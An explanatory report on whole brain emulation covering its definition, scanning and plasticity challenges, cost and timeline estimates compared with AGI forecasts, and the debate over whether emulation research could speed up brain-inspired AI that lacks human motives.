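# The risks of whole brain emulation, and whether AGI removes them

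## What is a whole brain emulation, and what sets it apart from other AI?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular brain, human or animal, on a computer. Technicians would scan the brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model. According to *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap that later work still builds on, the model should be faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original brain. A running copy of such a model is an emulation, which other writers call an upload, an em or a digital person. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and in October 2025 Schons wrote in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that no existing brain model, even of a worm, was fully accurate.

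### Emulation, simulation and AGI

A simulation only has to match what a system does, whereas an emulation must also reproduce the internal processes that produce the behavior, at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. Such a model picks up the diarist's style and opinions, and may pass for her in a short exchange. If asked about a childhood holiday she never wrote down, it will most likely make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain behind it. An emulation of the diarist would contain the memory, or would report that there was none.

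Sandberg and Bostrom also define the distinction mathematically. They describe the brain by a state *x*, which changes from moment to moment by a rule *f* that takes in the inputs *I*, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)). The brain's outputs are *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). A computer model has its own state *X* and rule *F*. It simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the brain only if *F* is the same rule as *f*, apart from a relabelling of the states. A model is unlikely to pass a strict version of this test, because brains are probably chaotic and tiny differences at the start would grow until the model and the original diverged. They therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Under this standard, the emulated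 engineer has to do something the engineer might have done, but not exactly what she would have done.

Less exact copies are possible too. A generic brain model would show the full range of human behaviour and could learn whatever a human can, but it would not have the memories or identity of any particular person. A partial brain emulation reproduces some of a brain's abilities, such as those of the visual system, without amounting to a person. Brain-inspired AI, which many authors call neuromorphic, borrows some of the brain's methods but does not copy any individual brain. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 guide to a book by Bostrom, points out that the result might be very unlike a human if its designers borrow only a few key insights.

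In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does nearly all mental work at least as well as people and that nobody copied from a brain. Some sources use broader categories. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) counts emulation as one of three kinds of AGI, alongside AGI built from the ground up and brain-inspired AGI, and places the generic brain model somewhere between brain-inspired AGI and emulation. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes emulation as a way to create a kind of artificial intelligence. The broad usage is reasonable, but the question of whether AGI would remove the risks of emulation needs the narrow definition, because it is confusing if emulation itself counts as AGI.

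The two technologies also require different knowledge. The economist Robin Hanson compared emulation to porting a program, which means moving it to a new kind of computer without rewriting it. A programmer can do this without understanding the program, as long as she understands the language it is written in. Similarly, *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) supposes that researchers might learn how small units of the brain behave without learning how the whole brain produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom largely agree, but add that researchers would need some understanding of the brain's larger functions, at least to know which data to collect and whether the model works.

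Whole brain emulation assumes that below some level of detail, the brain's workings can be ignored. Computers have such a level, so a programmer can reproduce what an old machine did without modelling the currents in its circuits. The roadmap concedes that emulation is infeasible if brains have no such level. Most of the experts at the workshop behind the roadmap guessed that the right level lay between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports an objection from the physicist Richard Jones, who thinks that a working model would have to simulate single molecules and that this puts emulation out of reach.

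### From a brain to a running model

The first step is to scan the brain's structure. In the method that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, take it out of the skull and cut it into slices that are often tens of nanometres thick. They photograph each slice, usually under an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces every neuron through the stack, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a complete map of the neurons and their connections.

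The parts of the brain that matter are too small to scan in a living person. At a synapse, the junction where two neurons meet, the gap is only 20 to 30 nanometres wide, and Schons puts the necessary resolution at 10 to 20 nanometres in each direction. Magnetic resonance imaging works harmlessly through the skull, but water molecules drift during the exposure, which Sandberg and Bostrom estimate limits the resolution to about 7.7 micrometres, hundreds of times too coarse. X-rays strong enough for the job would harm the tissue. A living brain also moves with each pulse of blood, in cats by a tenth of a millimetre or more, which is thousands of times the width of a synaptic gap. Perhaps tiny machines in the blood vessels could one day take the measurements from inside, or replace the brain piece by piece, but Sandberg and Bostrom expect slicing to come first, so the engineer will have died,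 or agreed to die, before the first copy of her runs.

A wiring diagram is not enough to run an emulation, so the second step is to work out how each part behaves: how strongly a synapse passes on a signal, when a neuron fires, and how both change with use. These changes, known as plasticity, are how a brain learns and remembers. Without them, the emulated engineer might answer questions about her old projects but could never master a new one. Schons holds that a faithful emulation must include the complete growth and pruning of connections.

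Electron microscopes show the brain's structure but very little of its chemistry. Researchers therefore record living neurons and adjust the model until its activity matches the recordings. They cannot do this for every cell in a large brain, so for a human they would have to infer much of the behaviour from the structure. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that large-scale slicing, together with laboratory experiments on nerve tissue, might be enough for this. Eth is very doubtful, arguing that much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and synapses, and that researchers will probably need nanoscale probes to observe it in a living brain.

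The third step is to run the model, which needs either a simulated body in a virtual environment or a robot. Hanson expected that an upload cut off from the world would go mad or attempt suicide, though he thought even crude eyes and fingers might be enough for it to write novels or do mathematics. The model also needs a very large computer. Schons describes a trial in which Jianfeng Feng's team at Fudan University ran a simplified model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,012 graphics processors. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours, or 120 times as long.

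### The engineer as software

Suppose all three steps succeed and a company holds the file from which the engineer runs. If it wants a thousand of her, it can copy the state of the running emulation onto new hardware a thousand times. The copies start out identical, then diverge as they have different experiences. None of them needs raising or training. Copying the file costs almost nothing, but running a thousand engineers takes a thousand times the computing power of running one.

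The company can also do things with her that no employer can do with a human being. It can pause a copy and restart her a year later, and for her no time will have passed. It can restore a copy from a backup after an accident and delete copies when the project ends. It can also alter a copy and go back to the saved version if it dislikes the result. Hanson feared that somebody would make such alterations brutally, with the equivalent of drugs or even torture, rerunning the experiment from the same starting point until it worked. He also foresaw a new kind of theft. A thief who steals one copy of the file can run the engineer in secret as often as his hardware allows, and she may know nothing about it.

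An emulation would also think faster on faster hardware. Eth cites an estimate from Hanson's later book, *The Age of Em* (2016), that emulations might generally think about 1,000 times as fast as people, and sometimes a million times as fast or more. Nobody has built machines that can do this, and the first emulations may not be that fast. Feng's model runs 120 times slower than real time.

Nothing in this list requires the engineer to have once been a person. An AGI is also software, so its owner could copy, pause, delete or edit it, run it faster, or lose it to thieves. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to another chapter of Bostrom's book, lists easy editing and unlimited duplication among the advantages of digital minds in general, and notes that duplicates could have well-aligned goals. If a danger comes only from a mind being software, replacing emulations with AGI does not obviously remove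 it.

The company can edit the engineer's file as easily as any other, but if it ported her brain without understanding it, it will not know which connections to change to make her better at geometry. Hanson put substantial redesign of uploaded minds late in his story, when the era of uploads ends.

Other properties do belong to emulations alone. The most discussed is that the emulated engineer already has human motives, so nobody has to work out how to specify them. Eth regards this as a safeguard, since compassion comes with the brain, at least to the extent that the scanned person had any. He adds that psychologists and psychiatrists already know something about spotting antisocial tendencies in such minds. 80,000 Hours is more guarded, because people can be selfish and cruel, and it is unclear whether ordinary motives would last in so strange an environment. Both points seem right. We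 know far more about what engineers want than about what an arbitrary AI might want, but not all of it is reassuring, and we have never observed people who have a thousand duplicates.

She also has an identity. Each of the thousand copies remembers the same wedding and the same promises, so it is unclear which of them is married, or which the courts should punish if one commits a crime. Hanson raised the question of punishment without settling it. He handled marriage by stipulation, imagining an uploaded contract lawyer whose original keeps her spouse, her job and her paintings while the copy starts from scratch. Real copies might not accept such terms. A thousand copies of an AGI would have no earlier life to divide up. It is also unsettled whether the engineer's copies would feel anything, but they would certainly act as if they did.

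Finally, every emulation, unlike AGI, depends on a scanned person. The emulated engineer at first knows only what the original knew when she died, so a company that wants an emulated surgeon must find a surgeon to scan or spend time retraining an emulated engineer. Somebody also has to choose whom to scan and whether to ask for that person's consent.

### How the idea developed

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined artificial parts gradually taking over the work of the brain, and credit Ralph Merkle's 1989 technical report with the first careful analysis. Hanson's 1994 essay was the first to look at the economics. He asked what would happen to wages, population and human values if uploads came before human-level AI. The 2008 roadmap grew out of a workshop in Oxford the year before and turned a loose idea into a list of technologies and open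 problems. The workshop deliberately left social and ethical questions for later. Bostrom took up some of them in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he treats emulation as one of several routes to minds far beyond the human level and asks whether it would be good for emulation to arrive before other forms of AI. The technical survey by Zanichelli and colleagues again sets ethics and society aside, so the argument about risk has been largely separate from the laboratory work.

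Hanson assumed that AI would be a harder problem than emulation. That assumption looks much weaker now than it did in 1994, so the questions have changed. What dangers would emulation bring? Would AGI remove them, either by arriving first or by removing any reason to emulate a brain? Would the answer change if there were several AGIs, each controlled by a different group and none able to dominate the others?

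## How near is human brain emulation, and will AGI come first?

AGI will very probably come first. As of late 2026 nobody has faithfully emulated any animal's brain. An optimistic date for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, whereas some forecasters expect AGI within a few years. It is harder to say how long emulation would take once AGI could do the research. That depends on how much of the delay comes from a shortage of ideas rather than a shortage of microscopes, tissue and time.

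### From worms to mice

Researchers have made the most progress with small animals. They have mapped all the wiring of the worm and the fly but have not yet recorded every neuron in any animal's brain at once. The table shows their progress. Most of its figures come from Zanichelli et al. (2025).

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once | What the best models do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
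| Roundworm | 300 | Whole nervous system, in about ten versions | About half | Crawl in zigzags towards a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished in 2025 | About 80 per cent | Hold position in moving water |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands | Reproduce the circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2 per cent of the brain | About a million | Reproduce activity in parts of the visual cortex |
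| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007 per cent of the brain | Small samples in hospital patients | Run at full size with guessed wiring |

Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, and critics of brain emulation often ask why no one has emulated it yet. The most advanced model, BAAIWorm, covers 136 of the worm's 300 neurons and controls a simulated body with 96 muscles. Schons replies in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that a crawling worm is unusually hard to record. Its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that no current software can track.

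This is a fair reply, but the worm also shows that wiring diagrams leave things out. Zanichelli and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers activated neurons in the worm's head and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often did not flow as the diagram predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. As many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age and sex, and nobody yet knows how much those differences matter.

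The zebrafish larva is easier to watch because it is transparent. A recent project recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish for about two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. The team then scanned the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. Having both kinds of data from one animal lets modellers learn how a neuron's structure relates to its activity. But the recording took only about one picture a second, roughly a hundred times too slow for the fastest neurons. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and in early 2026 people were still correcting the wiring diagram.

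The fruit fly has had the most publicity. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and ate. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company said it had connected a complete brain emulation to a simulated body. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the work more modestly, as an integration of parts that other groups had mostly published already. The brain is a 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues, with about 140,000 simplified neurons and 50 million connections. When the virtual fly touches sugar, the program activates its taste neurons and lets the activity spread. Every 15 milliseconds the program reads the output of a few descending neurons, which in a real fly carry commands from the brain to the body. Separate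 controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs.

Eon used only a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, and chose by hand how strongly each one should affect the body. Eon compares this to predicting a car's movements from the steering wheel and pedals without modelling the engine. The simulated visual system has so little effect on behaviour that the company calls it "decorative". Most importantly, plasticity, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, so the virtual fly cannot learn from experience and does not get hungry or full.

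Whether this counts as an emulation depends on the definition. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a web summary of their survey, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) say that an emulation must at least include nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome and a variety of cell types, and work at the speed at which neurons fire. Eon's fly comes close to meeting this minimum, but the minimum does not require the model to be accurate. Shiu co-wrote the survey, worked on the Eon fly and owns shares in the company, so he has an interest in a generous definition. Even so, according to the full survey, nobody had run a model in which the whole fly brain was active even at its resting level. In tests of Shiu's original model, most of the brain was silent.

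In September, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published a better map, covering the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, turns the brain's commands into leg movements, and Eon had to replace it with trained controllers. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* reports over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, making this the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. Even with AI to trace the neurons, the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take about 23 million years of labour, and human neurons are much larger and more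 branched than a fly's.

Microscopes can pick out single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain, because brain tissue scatters light. Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to record all 70 million neurons at once, so modellers would have to work out how most of them behave from their structure and chemistry alone. Nobody has shown that this is possible for a whole brain of any size. If it fails in the mouse, it will also fail in humans, whose brains are more than a thousand times larger.

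Some projects avoid the problem by aiming for less. In November 2026 Stanford University launched a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging, collected from roughly 100 people over five years, and that there are doubts about whether this will be feasible or useful. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, which runs the project, hopes to predict brain dynamics and speed up treatments. There is some precedent in mice, where a network trained on recordings from the visual cortex predicted how neurons would respond to new images. But the Stanford scanners measure blood flow and magnetic fields from outside the skull, and cannot see single neurons or synapses. A successful twin would be a simulation that imitates the brain's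 activity without copying the structure that produces it, so the project brings whole brain emulation closer only indirectly.

### Money, people and dates

Models of small brains are held back by a lack of data for setting each neuron's properties correctly, not by computing power. A single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, several times as many as a worm has. Human-scale models would also strain the hardware, mainly because processors spend so much time waiting for data from memory and from one another, but even a perfect computer couldn't run an accurate model without the missing data about neurons.

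Wiring data, at least, is becoming much cheaper. Mapping the first worm cost about $16,500 per neuron, while mapping small animals now costs about $100 per neuron. For rodents, whose neurons are bigger, correcting the software's mistakes alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. Schons calculates that mapping a human brain for a billion dollars would require a total cost of one cent per neuron.

New methods might close part of this gap. PATHFINDER, a program from Google Research, reduces human proofreading about eighty-fold by learning what real neurons look like and rejecting implausible joins. The non-profit E11 Bio makes each neuron produce its own mixture of proteins, which software can use like a barcode to match fragments of the same cell. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that proofreading a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion to $21 billion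 and that the whole project might take 17 years. Schons now thinks $100 million and about five years could be enough, though elsewhere in the same essay he says the low hundreds of millions. Either figure would be a large drop in three years, but nobody has yet tested these estimates on a whole mouse brain.

The field is also tiny. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring specialities. A few large donors could therefore speed it up or slow it down considerably.

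Schons thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a young zebrafish, within three to eight years for about $100 million. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher. The mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which could delay human emulation until almost 2100.

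These are informed guesses, based on dozens of conversations with experts, and each step assumes that the previous one succeeds. Sandberg's 2014 model of arrival dates treats the uncertainty more formally, but it predates most of the methods just described. Schons's dates are for a generic human brain, because researchers would have to pool data from many people. He gives no date for the further step of emulating one particular engineer, with her own memories and personality.

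### Scanning a human brain

Two existing techniques give a rough estimate of how long the scan would take. Both use expansion microscopy, which swells brain tissue in a gel so that an ordinary light microscope can show details that would otherwise be too small. The first, LICONN, swells tissue about sixteen-fold. Its images are sharp enough to trace every neuron, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that imaging a thousandth of a cubic millimetre took 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope running all year would cover about 1.35 cubic millimetres. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so scanning it would take nearly 900,000 microscope-years.

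The other technique, ExA-SPIM, records 946 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second, compared with 17 million for LICONN, but its images are far too coarse for tracing every neuron. If engineers could combine ExA-SPIM's speed with LICONN's sharpness, the scan would be 56 times faster than with LICONN, and about 16,000 microscopes could finish it in a year. At the present price of an ExA-SPIM system, $175,000 to $250,000, those microscopes would cost between $2.8 billion and $4 billion.

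The 16,000 figure comes from rough estimates made in 2026 with the help of an AI model, and it could be too low. Nobody has built the combined instrument. The price excludes the one or two thousand workers who would slice, swell and stain more than a million blocks of tissue, and storage for one to three zettabytes of images (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). Schons, extrapolating from current methods, estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion.

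The chemistry could raise the cost even more. A wiring diagram does not show which receptors sit at each synapse, so technicians have to stain the tissue for a few proteins at a time and image it again after each round. Schons mentions that an accurate model of a neuron might need hundreds of molecular labels. If each round showed five proteins, 200 labels would take 40 rounds, and the microscopes for a one-year scan would cost over $100 billion. Technicians would also need to choose the labels beforehand, because the process destroys the engineer's brain and they might not be able to go back for an important label they had left out.

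### Learning the rules of plasticity

Even with a perfect scan, the modellers would need to know how the engineer's brain would change afterwards. Neurons fire within milliseconds, and scientists have understood the basic physics of this for decades. But synapses strengthen and weaken over minutes or hours, and connections grow and disappear over days or weeks. Scientists know far less about these slower changes, which depend on genes, newly made proteins, hormones and sleep. An emulation without these changes might behave like the engineer for only a few seconds or minutes.

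Measuring how synapses throughout a brain change over time is very difficult. The microscopes that show them all in enough detail need dead tissue, so they capture each synapse at only one moment. Even for the zebrafish larva, Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial data on plasticity.

One possible solution is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate each one in a controlled way, preserve it after a set time and examine its molecules. Each experiment would show how one type of neuron in a particular starting state changes over an hour or a day when it receives certain signals. A million measurements might be enough if every type of neuron follows its own simple rules, but researchers might need a hundred million if the rules also depend on context and neighbouring cells. The same AI-assisted estimates put the cost at about $100 million for the smaller number and $5 billion to $10 billion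 for the larger, which is more than the microscopes for the scan would cost. Computer simulations of the molecules could replace some of these experiments, but for now each simulated measurement would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one.

Mistakes in the rules could be hard to notice. Antidepressants and sedatives can change a person's mood and memory through fairly small changes in brain chemistry. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might likewise pass every test on its first day, then gradually develop a different personality. But the rules probably differ less between people than the wiring does, so once researchers had learned them for one brain, they could reuse much of the work for the next.

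### How soon might AGI arrive?

AGI is forecast to arrive much sooner. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is a higher standard than AGI, which only has to do nearly all mental work as well as people.

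Measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, support the view that progress is fast. METR tracks how long a task can take a skilled human before a model's success rate falls to 50%. In March 2025 this was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. These tasks are largely software problems with answers that a computer can check, the kind of work AI does best.

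Results on other work are less impressive. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describe a growing gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but people and organisations to adapt much more slowly. This is a good reason to doubt that AGI will arrive in 2027 or 2028, especially since brain emulation involves many open-ended laboratory problems.

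It is a much weaker reason to expect emulation first. Emulation would come first only if AGI were delayed by more than 20 years while brain science kept to Schons's optimistic schedule. Better AI is one of the main reasons brain mapping has become cheaper, so if AI stalled, emulation would probably slow down too. The most likely exception is a long international ban on more advanced AI, combined with generous funding for brain research. Without something like that, emulation is very unlikely to come first.

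### How long would emulation take after AGI?

Now suppose AGI exists and a rich government or company wants to emulate the engineer as soon as possible. On the same rough estimates, this would take about six months if everything went extremely well, and more plausibly over a year.

AGI would speed up much of the work. It could trace neurons without human proofreaders, design better experiments and do the thinking of far more than 500 specialists. But neurons grown in dishes take one to three months to mature, and greater intelligence would not shorten that. Researchers would then want to scan at least one mouse, run the model and check that it behaved and learned like a mouse, because a mistake with a human brain could be irreversible. One round of such tests might take two months. The human scan would come last, and preserving, swelling and staining the tissue would take several weeks even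 with unlimited equipment. Each stage depends on the results of the one before, so researchers could not run them all at the same time even with more money.

Researchers could shorten the schedule by preserving and scanning human brains while still learning the rules of plasticity, at the risk of having to start again with another brain. They could also settle for an emulation without long-term plasticity, which would need the scan but not all the experiments on learning. Its owner could restart it from the same saved state every few minutes. If AGI arrived in the late 2030s, somebody might already have emulated a mouse, which would leave less work to do. A completely new scanning method would help most, but it seems unlikely because it would have to get petabytes of information (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes) out of a living brain without damaging it, and nobody knows of a signal that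 could carry that much.

The reasons to expect a longer delay seem stronger. A six-month schedule would leave perhaps three months for the human scan, which would require 64,000 of the fast microscopes, at a cost of $11 billion to $16 billion. Manufacturers make only a few hundred comparable instruments a year, so somebody would have to build the factories first. The tests may also fail several times, and five failed rounds with mice would add ten months. A careful team would probably want to try monkeys before a human. Even then, the only sure way to find out whether the emulated engineer remained herself for a year would be to run her for a year of her own time. That would probably take months, because the first emulations are likely to run at about human speed or only a few times faster.

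The six-month figure also assumes an AI far better than any human scientist. AGI that merely matched human experts would give the field many more researchers, but they would still have to wait for the same tissue. Similarly, Schons expects current AI to speed up some stages enormously, but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of steps that have to happen in order and can each go wrong.

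A delay of several years therefore seems more likely than six months, even for a well-funded project with AGI to help. That would still be very fast for brain science. If AGI arrived in 2028 and work on emulating a human began immediately, the first emulation might run in the early or mid-2030s, more than a decade before Schons's optimistic date.

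## Could research towards emulation make other AI more dangerous?

It could, although the danger is probably small at present and would end once AGI arrived. Researchers would learn a lot about how brains work long before they could emulate a particular person, and AI developers could use that knowledge to build powerful AI sooner. Such an AI would have some of the brain's abilities but would lack a particular person's motives, and those motives are the main reason to think emulation is comparatively safe.

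Bostrom described this spillover in The Conversation in 2014. He thought that before anyone could copy a mind with its beliefs and personality intact, cruder methods would produce "a distorted human-ish mind". Even before that, he thought, the work would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI". According to *Superintelligence 27*, a guide to the relevant part of his book, he regarded the two technologies as coupled, so people trying to build an emulation might get brain-inspired AI instead.

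Others had reached a similar view a few years earlier. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reports an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, where the vast majority thought emulation would make the arrival of AGI safer. But participants at a two-day workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, thought brain-inspired AI would probably come before emulation. Their best guess was that humanity should not speed up emulation technology, mainly because doing so would, if anything, bring superhuman AI sooner. The organisers admitted many shortcomings in how they had collected opinions. The workshop also took place before most of the recent progress in AI, which owes little to the brain.

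The argument depends on four claims: partial brain emulations will come before whole ones, AI developers will find them useful, developers will be able to get hold of them, and the AI they build will lack human motives.

### Partial emulations would come first

This claim is the most likely of the four to be true. To run the engineer, researchers would need to model the firing of her neurons, the slower changes by which she learns, her cortex, the older regions beneath it, and much else. Each of these problems can be partly solved, and some are far harder than others. Partial emulations would therefore come first unless researchers learned almost nothing for decades and then learned everything at once. The animal models built so far are partial. Eon's virtual fly has a wiring diagram and neurons that fire, but almost no plasticity, and the best mouse models cover only parts of the visual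 cortex.

A partial emulation could interest AI developers even if it looked nothing like a mind. A model of a single neuron might be enough, if it accurately reproduced how the neuron changes over days of use.

Hanson's comparison with porting a program suggests that researchers could copy the brain without understanding it, leaving nothing for others to borrow. This might work with a machine that recorded every atom, but the realistic proposals all save effort by working out which details matter, and that is a kind of understanding. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, makes a similar point in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), arguing that anyone who tried to emulate a brain would come to understand it along the way. Even copying without understanding would not help much, because a team that could copy a whole brain could also copy a small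 piece of cortex.

### Would AI developers want them?

Suppose a laboratory emulates a mouse well enough for it to learn its way through new mazes, and plans to try a monkey next. Meanwhile an AI company takes the model of the mouse's cortex, makes it a thousand times larger, roughly the size of a human cortex, and trains it on text and computer code. Nobody knows whether this would work, but if it did, the resulting AI would not be an emulation of a mouse or a person.

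Critics of emulation research have a good reply to people who dismiss this story but hope that emulations will protect us from dangerous AI. They assume that a human brain can do something important that other AI cannot. If so, researchers must at some point get that ability into a computer, and they will probably manage it before they have copied everything else about a person. The reply does not apply to people who want emulation for other reasons, such as reviving the dead from preserved brains.

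One objection is that understanding the parts of a brain does not tell you how to build an intelligent system from them. Knowing how transistors work does not tell a programmer how to write AI, and knowing how neurons work might not help much more. Neurons may be a slightly better guide, because they evolved to produce intelligence and every brain is a working example of how to connect them. But the comparison does suggest that a good model of a neuron could exist for many years before anyone built a powerful AI with it.

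The emulation research most useful for building other AI would probably be about how the brain learns. Without plasticity, the brain's ability to change with experience, an emulated engineer would be little more useful than a language model, which is already very good at applying what people know. A cautious project could leave plasticity out to avoid producing this knowledge, but the emulation would then lose most of its value. Current work is mostly about how neurons are connected and when they fire, so it is still some way from producing the dangerous knowledge about learning.

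### Could a project keep its results secret?

The field currently does little to limit who can use its research. Eon built its simulated fly largely from parts that other groups had published, and anyone else could have done the same.

A secret project would have to stay secret for decades. On Schons's figures, getting from the fly to a human would take more than 20 years and tens of billions of dollars. Thousands of people would work on it, and some would leave for AI companies. Rivals who merely heard that a method had worked would know where to spend their money. A closed team would also lose the help of outside scientists on a problem that may be too hard for any one group. Secrecy would be much easier if AGI did most of the work, but AGI would then already exist, so secrecy would protect little.

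At least one company already wants this kind of knowledge. Flourish has reportedly raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists has spoken of collecting data to discover the brain's core algorithm. Such interest makes leaks from emulation research more likely to matter, but somebody may also find the dangerous ideas without any help from that research.

### Power without a person's motives

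The brain's abilities and motives seem to come largely from different parts of it. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, Byrnes distinguishes the brain's learning systems from its steering systems. On this view, the cortex uses a fairly uniform method to learn almost anything, while older regions such as the hypothalamus supply the drives, including hunger, loneliness and probably compassion. An AI company would have an obvious use for the learning method but much less use for the drives, and could take the method and add whatever goals it liked.

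Bostrom also worried that developers who borrow from the brain could build AI without understanding it, like a student who passes an exam by copying a classmate's answers. He preferred AI built from mathematical first principles because its makers would be more likely to know what they were doing. But developers train today's leading AI systems on enormous amounts of data and understand their inner workings poorly, so brain-inspired AI might be no harder to understand than the AI it replaced.

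The same problem could affect the emulation itself. Modellers will never be able to measure everything in the engineer's brain, and they may be tempted to fill the gaps with machine learning, putting an adjustable component wherever data are missing and training the whole model until it performs well. Researchers already do a version of this with some fly models, tuning unknown values until the model performs a task or matches the fly's behaviour.

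This is harmless for a fly, but for the engineer it would weaken the main reason to trust her emulation. Suppose the modellers do not know how her synapses change overnight, so they train a substitute rule that makes the emulation good at learning engineering. Many rules besides hers would pass that test, so the training might never find the one that made her slow to anger or loyal to her friends. The emulation could then become less like her over the following months. Its builders would also have shown AI companies how to make something more capable by combining pieces of a brain with machine learning.

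How much this matters depends on what the modellers train the substitute to match. Training it to match detailed recordings of real neurons would keep it much closer to human biology than training it to score well on an engineering test. But researchers lack such recordings, especially of slow changes deep in the human brain.

Some critics conclude from these claims that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the emulation problem would do harm, and that only near-complete success would do good. They argue that a truly human emulation might help people survive the arrival of more powerful AI, but a project that stopped halfway would leave only the parts that other AI developers could borrow. Since most ambitious projects stop partway, these critics regard emulation research as harmful by default. The percentages are illustrative, because nobody can measure how much of the problem is solved.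 The critics seem right that partial success would do harm and near-complete success would do good, but the amount of harm is much less certain and depends heavily on which parts of the problem researchers solve first.

### The dispute over mapping connections

Byrnes shares much of this worry. He hopes scientists will reverse-engineer the cortex later rather than sooner. But he thinks connectomics, the mapping of the brain's connections, would help researchers give AI good motives more than it would help them make AI powerful.

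His reason is that a connectome would reveal more about some brain regions than others. Scientists have studied the cortex for decades, in tens of thousands of papers, and have already mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in detail. Because the cortex is fairly uniform, a map of the rest might add little. A map also records the brain at only one moment, so it can show what the brain has learned but is a poor guide to how the brain learned it.

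The steering regions are far less uniform. They contain perhaps a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, each with its own function, and specialist laboratories characterise about ten of them a year, a rate at which the work would take centuries. A whole-brain map would not by itself reveal which cells produce compassion, but it could help those laboratories decide where to look. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, criticise existing maps for covering pieces of cortex and omitting the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. They think understanding these circuits could help researchers design the reward functions that determine what an AI learns to want. Developers now usually train a model on people's ratings of its answers, which shapes what it does but may not change its internal drives.

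A further argument for this kind of work is that if nobody deliberately studies why people are kind, AGI may well arrive before anyone knows. AI companies have to discover good learning methods to build AGI, so somebody will do that research anyway, but they do not need to understand human kindness.

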